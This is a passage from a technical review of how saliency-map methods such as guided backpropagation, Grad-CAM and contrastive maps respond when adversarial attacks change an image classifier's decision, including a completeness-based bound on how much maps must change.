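A single map that stays the same when the network is fooled is therefore not enough to show that a method ignores the network's decision. The case against guided backpropagation is much stronger because the theorem and the results from the 10,000 pictures and the random dense layers all support it, though other researchers argue that its maps carry some class information.

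The panda result does not contradict the airliner test either, because Selvaraju and colleagues kept the explained class fixed, while the panda test followed the winning class. Grad-CAM's maps also differ between classes much more than guided backpropagation's do. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) compared VGG-16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on each picture. The average correlation between the two maps, computed on a summary of the edges in each, was 0.99 for guided backpropagation, 0.44 for the plain gradient and 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

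The choice of classes affects such results. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) instead compared maps for the top two classes and measured how much the most salient 5% of pixels overlapped. Most of the five Grad-CAM-type methods they tested failed to separate the classes by this measure. The top two classes are more likely to share evidence than the top and bottom ones, so some of this overlap may be correct.

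### Why movement is not enough

A method that returned fresh random noise for every picture would pass the panda test. Binder and colleagues proved that uninformative noise also gets nearly the best possible score on a popular test that replaces a network's upper layers with random ones and rewards methods whose maps change most. They add that gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which helps the plain gradient on this kind of test. They recommend using the test only to detect whether a map responds to the network at all, and not to rank methods whose maps do.

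They also compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by replacing the 30 highest-rated regions one after another with blurred copies and tracking the network's score. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient. But as with Eigen-CAM, a map that hardly depends on the class can do well on clean pictures with one main object, so a good result here doesn't show that a method can explain an attack.

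The plain gradient also did poorly in Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, on a test that removes the highest-rated pixels from the training pictures and retrains the network. If a method finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. The area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.5568 for the plain gradient and 0.5562 for a random ranking. Guided backpropagation did only slightly better, at 0.5504.

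Kim and colleagues used the panda test to support their own method, RectGrad. It passes a signal back through a unit only if the unit's output multiplied by the signal exceeds a threshold, which they usually set so that only the top 2% get through. They attacked pictures given to another network, Inception V4, and RectGrad's maps often changed greatly. In some cases, neither RectGrad's maps nor the other methods' maps changed much, and they suggested that the attack might have altered the ReLU states only trivially. They concluded that RectGrad was at least as class-sensitive as the other methods.

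Khakzar and colleagues kept the picture fixed and got a different result. RectGrad's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes had a correlation of 0.99, the same as for guided backpropagation. The networks differed, so this does not directly refute the earlier result. But a map with so few marked pixels could change visibly when a small alteration to the picture pushes different units over the threshold, even if the class has little influence on the map. Khakzar and colleagues were equally cautious about the plain gradient, whose maps changed with the class but on many pictures still did not look class-specific.

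### Why other modified rules lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in a larger family of methods. Several of these methods, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same output. The class determines the starting vector, so in the limit the class affects only the map's overall size or sign, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference in size.

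A small invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer multiplies the signal by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the signals for two classes start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, starts at 0.

| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
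| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

When Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random class, methods with this problem gave almost identical maps. Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided it. DeepLIFT compares the picture with a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other as it works backward through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too.

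Their proof does not cover guided backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the signal itself and so is not a simple product of matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a common explanation for both groups. It extends the image-recovery theorem to RectGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition, and replaces the Gaussian assumption with a weaker assumption that the random weights have no preferred direction.

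Zheng and colleagues also dispute that these methods ignore the upper layers altogether. Replacing the upper layers' weights with random ones left the maps largely intact, but setting most of the weights to zero removed much of the maps' content. They therefore read the maps as showing which information from the picture the network used, not how important each pixel was. On that reading, an unchanged map of the attacked panda could correctly show what information got through the network without showing how that information came to favour "busby".

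## A map of the evidence for the wrong class over the right one

Nie and colleagues took the panda's unchanged map as a reason to distrust guided backpropagation. Gu and Tresp agreed that a map should change when an attack changes the network's answer, but they thought guided backpropagation did record some information about the class, which the usual way of drawing the maps hid. They argued that maps should follow the network's decision more openly than anyone before them. They granted that finding the object in an attacked picture might be an advantage, but said saliency methods "should reflect the strong reaction of deep neural networks" and so give different maps for clean and attacked pictures.

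They reason that an attack makes the network's answer wrong by changing the ranking of the logits. The same pixels can contribute to the logits of several classes, so to explain why a network classifies a vulture as a kite, another bird of prey, a map should show where the difference between the two logits comes from.

This part of the argument is sound, since softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. But the map Gu and Tresp propose may not show where the difference between the wrong class's logit and the right class's comes from.

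### Subtracting one map from another

Gu and Tresp started with VGG-16, fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC2012, a set of photographs that often contain objects of several classes. For each validation picture with more than one label, they made a guided backpropagation map for every class present and compared the maps in pairs. When they recorded only which pixels had a signal, the two maps in a pair agreed on almost every pixel. They then compared the strength of the maps. The difference between the two averages, divided by the larger one, ranged from 0 to 0.8, and the same measure for the maximum values covered a similar range.

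They concluded that the maps for two classes cover the same pixels but differ in their values, and that a relatively large value marks a pixel that supports the class. To extract these pixels, they treat the red, green and blue channels separately. For the red channel, the map for class k over class m is

D_r = max(0, S_rᵏ/|S_rᵏ| − S_rᵐ/|S_rᵐ|),

where S_rᵏ is the red channel of the guided backpropagation map for class k, and |S_rᵏ| is the sum of its values. Dividing by the maximum would be simpler, but the maximum is often an outlier. A single total for all three channels causes a different problem. If red makes up a much smaller share of class k's map than of class m's, the subtraction leaves nothing in the red channel.

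Here is an invented example with one channel and three regions.

| Map | Head | Wings | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Kite | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Vulture, divided by its total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Kite, divided by its total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Vulture over kite | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kite over vulture | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The method works only if the two classes distribute their strength differently over the picture, which the VOC2012 measurements don't quite establish. They show a difference between averages, which is a difference in overall size, and the method divides that out. If the kite map were (3, 1.5, 0.5), exactly half the vulture map, the averages would differ by 0.5 on Gu and Tresp's measure, but both contrast maps would be blank. Comparing the maps after normalisation would have tested whether the distributions differ.

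Normalisation also weakens the connection with the logits. Each normalised channel sums to 1, so the difference between two channels sums to zero, regardless of which class won or by how much. In the earlier two-feature example, subtracting the normalised contribution maps gives (−0.34, 0.34) for B over A on the changed input, instead of the true contrast of (−1.0, 1.7). In the table above, the kite map is nowhere larger than the vulture map before normalisation, yet after normalisation the wings and the background appear as evidence for "kite" over "vulture".

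### The sheepdog and the vulture

Gu and Tresp then attacked ImageNet pictures in three ways, again using VGG-16. The fast gradient sign method, which Nie and colleagues had used on the panda, takes one step. The basic iterative method takes several smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a successful perturbation with a small overall length.

Gu and Tresp found that, with every method except their own, the maps for the predicted class looked the same on the clean and attacked pictures. Their contrast map of a sheepdog marked the dog's head on the clean picture, but marked the background and parts of the body after the attacks. For the vulture, it marked the head when the network classified the picture as a vulture and the wings when it classified it as a kite. Their claim that existing methods always give similar maps for clean and attacked pictures is too broad, because the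 plain gradient map of the panda had changed greatly.

The paper does not state which class it subtracted in the ImageNet tests. In its formula, m is any other class, and ImageNet offers 999 candidates. Suppose the tests mapped "vulture" over "kite" for the clean picture and "kite" over "vulture" for the attacked one. In the table, the first map marks only the head, and the second marks only the wings and the background. Both come from the same two guided backpropagation maps, so they could differ this way even if the attack changed neither of those maps.

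This would happen with any numbers, because a pixel with a larger value in one normalised map has a smaller value in the other, so the two contrast maps can never mark the same pixel in the same channel. The panda test showed that guided backpropagation maps hardly change under attack. Reversing the order of the classes could therefore account for most of the movement from head to wings.

To isolate the effect of the attack, one would map the same two classes, in the same order, on both the clean and the attacked picture. A map of "kite" over "vulture" on the clean picture would show which pixels already favoured "kite". Comparing it with the same map on the attacked picture would show what the attack had changed.

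Gu and Tresp also infer that a fooled network is relying on the wrong parts of the picture. A contrast map can't show this, because it leaves out whatever supports both classes equally. The network may have relied heavily on the vulture's head to predict "kite", but if the head supported "vulture" just as much, the subtraction would remove the head from the map.

Subtracting two nearly identical maps can also leave only noise. The theorem of Nie and colleagues implies that guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for any two classes in a large random network. The small difference would be due to chance, but rescaling it for display would make it look as strong as any other map. Gu and Tresp could have checked for this by applying their method to a network with random weights, but they report no such test.

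### Failed attacks as a control

Gu and Tresp also separated the attacks that fooled the network from those that did not. For the vulture picture, the contrast map stayed on the head when an attack failed and marked the wings when one succeeded.

The panda test did not include a failed attack as a control. A failed attack also makes small, deliberate changes to the pixels, so if a method's maps shift with every slight change, they should shift after a failed attack too. The contrast map did not shift, at least in the pictures that Gu and Tresp show, which is some evidence that it does not simply respond to noise.

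However, the control does not separate the effect of the attack from the effect of changing the explained class. The map explains "vulture" after a failed attack, because the network still predicts it, but "kite" after a successful one. The three-region example produces the same pattern even though its guided backpropagation maps never change. Mapping the evidence for "kite" over "vulture" after the failed attacks too would help separate the two effects. If that map already marked the wings, the change of class would be enough to explain the result.

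The size of the perturbations matters too. If the failed attacks used smaller perturbations, we would expect almost any method to produce a steadier map. Gu and Tresp don't report whether the perturbations in the two groups were similar in size.

Gu (2023) later made a related comparison in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, using vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use attention weights to combine information from them. Gu altered one patch at a time, either with ordinary corruption or with pixels chosen to fool the network. The network gave little attention to the corrupted patches and still classified the picture correctly, but its attention concentrated on the adversarial patches when it was fooled into a wrong answer.

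In this comparison, switching the explained class can't have moved the map. Attention rollout, the technique Gu cites for making such maps, combines the attention weights of successive layers without taking a class as input. The evaluator also knows where the attack is, which is rarely possible when an invisible perturbation covers the whole picture. But attention shows only which patches the network drew information from, not how that information favoured the wrong class over the right one.

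### Changing the highlighted pixels

Gu and Tresp also tested their maps on pictures altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. They ranked each picture's pixels according to each saliency map, perturbed a percentage of the highest-ranked ones, and measured the network's accuracy. Perturbing the pixels chosen by their contrast maps restored more accuracy than perturbing those chosen by the other methods' maps. Perturbing too many pixels lowers accuracy again because it also destroys the features of the real object. They offer the test as evidence that their maps find the pixels responsible for the misclassification, not as a defence against the attack.

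The accuracy may instead have recovered because changing enough pixels anywhere in the image undoes the attack. An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, and an attack that keeps the perturbation small often leaves the image only just across the class boundary. Maps from other saliency methods restored less accuracy, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Gu and Tresp mention no baseline of randomly selected pixels, which would have shown how much accuracy returns without any map.

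In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) replaced a 9-by-9 patch around the highest point of each saliency map with average pixel values and measured how far the correct class's score fell. For VGG-16, the score fell by an average of 0.08 when the patch was placed at random and by at least 0.37 with every saliency method. However, these images had not been attacked, so the patch had no adversarial perturbation to disrupt.

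Even if the contrast maps beat random selection on attacked pictures, they might do so by finding where the perturbation has the most effect. Those pixels would help to explain why the network's answer changed from "vulture" to "kite", but they might reveal little about what in the bird's appearance supports "kite". One could test whether the maps are finding where the perturbation has the most effect by restoring the original pixel values at the marked locations and leaving the rest of the perturbation in place.

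The results also assume an attacker unaware of the saliency method, since all three attacks target only the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the map could try to control it too. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers produced arbitrary maps by altering the input or retraining the network.

Their own experiments used the second route, fine-tuning networks so that saliency maps would move to the edges of the picture, then measuring how much each type of map changed. For one network, ResNet-50, the mean squared change was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for a version that explained the class's lead over the average of its rivals. This suggests that a contrast map can be harder to manipulate. But the training appears to have targeted ordinary maps, so the experiments don't show how much the contrast map would change if someone targeted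 it directly.

### Which class to compare with

In a 2018 paper, Gu and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same map for a network's top three classes, and even for ten randomly chosen classes together. They attributed this to the ReLU units and max-pooling, which determine which pixels can receive any relevance, whatever the class. To correct it, they subtracted a map for an opposite concept, such as "non-zebra". In one version, they represented "non-zebra" by dividing the zebra score equally among all the other classes. Their form of relevance propagation preserves total relevance, so the two maps needed no normalisation.

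In pictures of zebras and elephants, these contrast maps separated the two animals. Maps for similar classes still looked similar, which Gu and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation. A map that contrasts a vulture with all other classes may still highlight much of what vultures share with kites.

Another objection, raised by Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, is that penalizing every other class equally can cancel evidence that belongs to the explained class and can assign its relevance to the wrong pixels. They instead weight each rival by its softmax probability, as happens in a Grad-CAM map of a probability, so the strongest rival receives the largest penalty.

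Piland and colleagues showed how much a contrastive map depends on the comparison class. They modified Grad-CAM to explain a class's lead over either the average of all the other logits or the highest of them. They tested both versions on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with four networks, rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1. The average version produced almost the same maps as ordinary Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. The version that used the highest rival logit differed from ordinary Grad-CAM by 0.03 to 0.09. Readers therefore learn little from a label such as "contrastive" unless they also know the comparison class.

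A contrast map can move to different parts of the object when the rival class changes. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bird with a yellow neck and chest. Ordinary Grad-CAM marked the yellow area, but three similar species were yellow too. The contrast map moved to the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of the three was used for comparison, although the picture, the network and the predicted class stayed the same. This movement is correct, because each map shows what separates the predicted class from a different rival. A different contrast map is therefore not in itself a sign that an attack has changed the evidence.

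Zhang and colleagues also subtract earlier than Gu and Tresp, taking the second class's Grad-CAM weights from the first's before the step that removes negative values. By default they scale the second class's weights by 0.6, which leaves more of the whole object visible. Subtracting finished maps gave noisier results and can also lose real evidence. If a region counts against "kite" by 2 and against "vulture" by 5, it favours "kite" over "vulture" by 3, but both finished Grad-CAM maps show zero there. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU unit, so subtracting its finished maps can't recover them either.

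Several recent methods choose the comparison class automatically. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the questions "Why A?" and "Why A and not B?" require separate maps and tests. For B, they use the second-highest-scoring class in the same semantic group as A, such as another type of car. Williamson and colleagues instead use the classes that the network most often confuses with A, and remove from A's gradient the direction it shares with the average gradient of those classes.

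These rules suit ordinary mistakes between similar classes, but they can miss the original class after an attack. For the picture of a dog and cat that VGG-16 classified as an airliner, the semantic rule would compare "airliner" with a related vehicle, because "boxer" belongs to another group. The confusion rule would probably miss "boxer" too, since networks seldom mistake airliners for dogs. Probability weights would not single out the dog either, because the tiger cat's probability was about 5,900 times the boxer's and its penalty would be larger by the same factor. The attacker can specify "boxer" by hand, but a user who receives only the attacked picture may not know that it is the relevant comparison.

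The tests of these methods have a similar difficulty. Elisha and colleagues black out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10% and track the difference between the two classes' probabilities. This is a reasonable way to test a contrast map on a clean picture, but on an attacked one, blacking out pixels would also remove part of the perturbation. Some measures also favour a particular comparison. Zhang and colleagues mask the top 5% of pixels and measure how much more the predicted class's probability falls than its closest rival's. The result was 0.174 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.198 when they compared the class with the network's second choice. They acknowledge that this comparison directly optimises the measure. Eriksson and colleagues made a similar objection to *Why Not Other Classes?*, which used class probability to evaluate maps computed from class probabilities.

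### Separating the two logits

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, explain the difference between two logits directly and then separate it into its two parts. Instead of pixels, they use concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, ten for each class. They apply Integrated Gradients to the logit difference, starting from a baseline with every concept absent. A concept scores positive if it favours the first class and negative if it favours the second.

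The score for concept i is Pᵢ + Qᵢ, where Pᵢ is its contribution to the first logit and Qᵢ is its contribution to the second with the sign reversed. A concept with Pᵢ = 2 and Qᵢ = −2 supports both classes equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. An ordinary contrast map would leave it blank, but looking at Pᵢ and Qᵢ separately shows that the network responded to it.

Many of the important beagle concepts also raised the logit for English foxhounds, which the network often confuses with beagles. One concept extracted for beagles favoured "foxhound" over "beagle". More of the same concepts clearly favoured "beagle" over "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed the network confuses with beagles less often.

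Visser and colleagues checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the network's activations. This moved the logit difference in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. They advise caution about the exact size of the scores because the concepts only approximate the activations.

They mention misclassification as a use for the method, but their experiments do not include adversarial examples. Comparing the two parts for the vulture image before and after an attack could show whether the attack had raised the kite logit, lowered the vulture logit, or both. A single contrast map can't distinguish these cases. However, concepts extracted from ordinary pictures of vultures or kites might not capture what an invisible perturbation adds.

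## How much a map must change when the decision changes

Most of the researchers discussed so far judged by eye whether a map had changed. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead derived the minimum change that every successful attack must cause in the maps, provided the maps satisfy completeness.

Earlier studies had found that a network could give a wrong answer while the map for a single class still looked much the same. Boopathy and colleagues replied that comparing maps for one class is not enough, because an attack can succeed by lowering the original class's logit, raising the attack class's logit, or both. They therefore measure the maps of both classes.

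### The two-class bound

Let x be the clean picture and x′ the attacked one, y the original class and y′ the attack class. Write f(x, c) for the logit of class c and I(x, c) for its map. The L1 distance between two maps, written ‖ ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute differences between their values. The discrepancy D is the average L1 change of the two maps:

D = ½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁ )

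If each map adds up to its class's logit, then every successful attack satisfies

D ≥ ½ ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ).

The right-hand side is half the original class's lead over the attack class on the clean picture and does not depend on the perturbation. The proof takes four steps.

1. The original class's map adds up to f(x, y) before the attack and f(x′, y) after it. The decreases in its values, counting increases as negative, therefore add up to f(x, y) − f(x′, y).
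2. The sum of the absolute changes can't be smaller than this, so ‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ ≥ f(x, y) − f(x′, y).
3. In the same way, the attack class's map gives ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁ ≥ f(x′, y′) − f(x, y′).
4. Adding the two inequalities gives 2D ≥ [f(x, y) − f(x, y′)] + [f(x′, y′) − f(x′, y)]. The second bracket is the attack class's lead after the attack, which can't be negative if the attack succeeded. Dropping it and halving gives the bound.

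An Integrated Gradients map sums to the logit minus the baseline's logit, but the proof still works because the baseline's logit cancels in the first step.

In the earlier two-feature example, the contribution map for class A changed by (−1.5, 0.7) and the map for class B by (−0.5, 1.4). The absolute changes add up to 2.2 and 1.9, so D is 2.05. Class A had led by 1, which gives a bound of 0.5. Keeping the bracketed term that the proof drops would raise the bound to 0.85, because B led by 0.7 afterwards. D is still larger because one value fell and the other rose in each map, and absolute changes don't cancel.

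The invented network with the boxer and the airliner shows why the measure must cover more than one class. The boxer map stayed at (10, 0), so a measure based on that class alone would be zero. The airliner map went from (2, 2) to (28, 28), so D is 26, far above the bound of 3.

### Testing the bound with attacks that try to keep the maps still

Boopathy and colleagues mostly used class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. It works on networks that average each final feature map over all positions and then compute every logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Summing the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight for a class, gives a map that adds up to that class's logit, apart from any constant term.

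In one example, an attack made the network classify a picture of a monkey as a fish. It weakened the map for "monkey" and strengthened the map for "fish". The attack used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps to increase the network's error while keeping every pixel value within a set distance of the original.

They then looked for attacks that fooled the network while changing the maps as little as possible, using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet pictures grouped into a few broad classes). They divided each map's change by the range of values in the clean map. On Restricted ImageNet, the remaining L1 change in the CAM maps was 62.0 when they tried to preserve the maps of both classes, and 49.3 when they tried to preserve only the original class's map. On MNIST the figures were much closer, at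 3.27 and 3.07.

Larger perturbations helped the attacker less under the two-class measure than under the one-class measure. On Restricted ImageNet, the relative change in the discrepancy, divided by the relative increase in perturbation size, was 0.033 for two classes and 0.101 for one. For the monkey picture, an attack that kept the "monkey" map steady changed the "fish" map even more than an ordinary attack did.

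These results support the use of two classes, but on MNIST it was difficult to keep even one class's map unchanged. The bound was fairly close to the actual discrepancy. For small networks, the median discrepancy on MNIST was 9.82 and the median bound was 8.11; on CIFAR-10, they were 4.36 and 3.54.

### Training a network to keep its maps steady

The bound also implies that if no permitted perturbation can change the two maps by half the original margin, none can change the network's answer to that attack class. Boopathy and colleagues therefore trained networks with a penalty on changes in the maps.

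A defender doesn't know which class an attacker will choose, so the penalty adds half the change in the correct class's map to half the sum of the changes in all the other maps, each weighted by its class's probability on the perturbed picture. If an attack succeeds, the attack class gets the largest of these weights. One version, Int, searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most. Another, Int2, searches for the perturbation that most increases the classification error, then penalises the resulting change in the maps. Both versions train the classifier itself on clean pictures only.

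The table compares them with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked pictures correctly. It shows accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures attacked with 200 steps of PGD, with the largest change allowed to each pixel value in brackets.

| Training | MNIST (0.3) | MNIST (0.4) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet (8/255) |
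|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 76.5% | 6.0% | 77.0% | 4.0% |
| Adversarial | 89.0% | 0% | 72.0% | 17.0% | 79.0% | 7.0% |
| Int, correct class's map only | 12.5% | 8.0% | 68.5% | 6.5% | – | – |
| Int | 79.0% | 14.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 66.0% | 28.0% |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 69.0% | 29.0% | 65.5% | 26.5% |

The one-class version gave little protection, which is good evidence that the second map matters. The comparison with adversarial training is less clear. On MNIST, adversarial training did better at 0.3, the perturbation size used in training, and Int and Int2 did better only on larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Int and Int2 did better at the training size of 8/255, and combining Int2 with adversarial training gave the best result at that size, 33.5%. On Restricted ImageNet, all the robust methods used training perturbations of 0.003, about a tenth of the size in the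 table. Int and Int2 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures there.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, applied a similar idea to CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class. They fine-tuned a copy of CLIP so that its map for an attacked picture resembled the original model's map for the clean picture. The two versions of their method improved accuracy under attack by 9.58% and 11.95% over earlier methods, across 16 data sets. The researchers also trained the copy directly on attacked pictures, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the maps.

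Such training aims to keep both the map and the answer the same. Its success is not a reason to want the map to stay the same after an attack has fooled the network. For complete maps, the bound implies that the two maps cannot both stay exactly the same in that case, unless the original class had no lead before the attack.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the total change in the two maps, but not where it occurs. In this invented example, a picture has three regions, and an attack changes the network's answer from "crow" to "teapot".

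| Map | Clean picture | Attacked picture | L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | (6, 3, 1) | (3, 1.5, 0.5) | 5 |
| Teapot | (2, 1, 1) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| Crow, divided by its largest value | (1, 0.5, 0.17) | (1, 0.5, 0.17) | 0 |
| Teapot, divided by its largest value | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The crow logit falls from 10 to 5 and the teapot logit rises from 4 to 6, an average change of 3.5, which is above the bound of 3. But the crow map has halved in strength and the teapot map has grown by half, so after rescaling, each map looks the same as it did before the attack. Subtracting the unscaled teapot map from the unscaled crow map does reveal the change. The result goes from (4, 2, 0) to (0, 0, −1), so teapot's lead comes from the third region alone.

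The change can also be too thinly spread to see. Suppose an Integrated Gradients map has 150,528 values, with the positive ones adding up to 255 and the negative ones to −245. The values sum to 10, and their absolute values sum to 500. A change with an L1 distance of 5 would satisfy the bound for a margin of 10, but it is only 1% of the sum of absolute values. If the change were spread evenly, its Euclidean length would be only 5/388, or about 0.013, so a measure based on Euclidean distance could miss it.

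How thinly a change in a logit can spread across the map's pixels probably depends on how the network was trained. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares gradient maps of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The maps are noisy after ordinary training but sparse after adversarial training, with large values at relatively few pixels. If a logit depends on fewer pixels, a change in it is spread over fewer pixels.

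The bound does not apply to methods without completeness. In the two-feature example, both classes' gradient maps stayed the same while the decision flipped, so D was zero. Guided backpropagation does not satisfy completeness either, so its nearly unchanged maps of the panda don't contradict the theorem. The Grad-CAM maps of the dog and the cat don't contradict it either. Much of the change may have been in the map for "airliner", which was not in the figure.

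### Why studies disagree about what happens to maps

Some studies report that maps collapse or spread out under attack, and others report that they stay in place. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, found both results with the same network, attack and saliency method by changing only which class the map explained.

The researchers trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD, which changes all the pixels slightly, and with a pixel attack, which changes a few pixels strongly. For each attack, they compared saliency maps of the clean and attacked pictures for the predicted class, the original class and the attack class.

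| Method and explained class | PGD | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, predicted class | Spreads out | Shifts to the changed pixels |
| Guided backpropagation, original class | Spreads out | Changes little |
| Guided backpropagation, attack class | Spreads out | Changes clearly |
| Grad-CAM, predicted class | Stays in the same region | Moves towards or away from the changed pixels |
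| Grad-CAM, original class | Strongly distorted | Changes little |
| Grad-CAM, attack class | Moves to where the original class's map had been | Changes clearly |

Under PGD, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class seems steady only because the predicted class switches from the original class to the attack class. The original class's map no longer highlights the region it did before the attack, and the attack class's map now highlights that region. The same switch could explain why other methods' maps for the predicted class looked unchanged to Gu and Tresp. Following the top class can therefore hide a change, as well as create one as it did in the two-feature example.

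The distorted maps for the original class seem to conflict with the airliner test, where the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" stayed on the animals. One possible reason is that Selvaraju and colleagues differentiated logits, while the formulas in Kotyan and Vargas's paper differentiate probabilities. As in the invented boxer network, a probability map can become distorted even if the evidence for the original class is intact.

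This may also explain a pattern that Kotyan and Vargas reported. In some pictures, one class's Grad-CAM map moved away from a changed pixel while another's concentrated on it, and they suggested that the network had learned complementary features. But class probabilities add up to 1, so when two classes share nearly all the probability, raising one must lower the other. If the paper's code follows its formulas, the two maps would be nearly opposite whatever features the network had learned.

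All of these comparisons were made by eye, on one network and small images. Guided backpropagation's maps spread out in this study but hardly changed for the panda in the other. The two studies used different networks, data and attacks, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference.

### Recent measurements

Maps can also move in vision-language models even though the explained class stays the same. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) made CLIP maps using the phrase for the correct class, before and after an attack. They made each map by multiplying the image's features at each position by the phrase's features. Under attack, the maps moved to other objects or to the background, or disappeared.

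Switching classes can't explain that result. But Yu and colleagues rescale every map, so the maps don't show how much evidence for the correct class was left. In their later paper, they found that the maps sometimes marked irrelevant regions even on clean pictures, which makes a shift hard to interpret in those cases. *XSPA* (2026) similarly reports that Grad-CAM maps of vision-language models broke up into several weaker patches or moved away from the main object.

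The minimum change also depends on the strength of the attack. If we keep the bracket that Boopathy and colleagues drop, the minimum is half the original class's lead before the attack plus half the attack class's lead after it. Complete maps therefore need to change less under an attack that stops just across the class boundary, such as DeepFool, than under one that makes the network very confident in the wrong answer. For the airliner photograph, the gap between "boxer" and "airliner" moved by more than 45 logits, so complete maps of those two classes would have changed by more than 22 on average.

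Studies also differ in how often their attacks succeed. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) attacked vision transformers in six ways. One of the transformers, ViT-B/16, classified 79.34% of clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 4.10% under PGD but only to 39.82% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, with the same limit on the change per pixel value. An average over all the pictures attacked with the one-step method would therefore include many that did not fool the network.

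This affects how to interpret the results in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026). Sengupta and Anastasio used the one-step attack on classifiers of retinal scans, chest X-rays and brain scans, and averaged the correlation between clean and attacked maps over the whole test set. Their own method had a lower average correlation than any existing method they tested, and it was close to zero for the retinal scans and X-rays.

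With two classes, as in the X-ray task, Sengupta and Anastasio's map is proportional to the gradient of the difference between the two logits, which makes it a kind of contrast map. But it may also be as noisy as the plain gradient, and two unrelated noise maps would also have a correlation near zero. Sengupta and Anastasio warn that a low correlation shows sensitivity to the perturbation and is not evidence of faithfulness on its own.

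Correlation also ignores a map's overall strength, so the crow map that halved in strength has a correlation of exactly 1 with the original. Kendall's rank correlation, which Boopathy and colleagues print under their example maps, has the same limitation because it compares only the order of the values. It can't detect the kind of change that their theorem guarantees.

In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared three similarity measures and preferred Pearson correlation, counting maps as consistent above 0.6 and inconsistent below 0.4. They found misclassified pictures with consistent maps for every method they tested, but these were extremely rare among random perturbations. With the 0.6 threshold, the crow and teapot maps would both count as consistent, although their L1 change exceeds the bound.

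*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) instead tests maps under PGD attack by using them to separate the object from its background. A map scores well if it stays on the object, whatever class the network now predicts.

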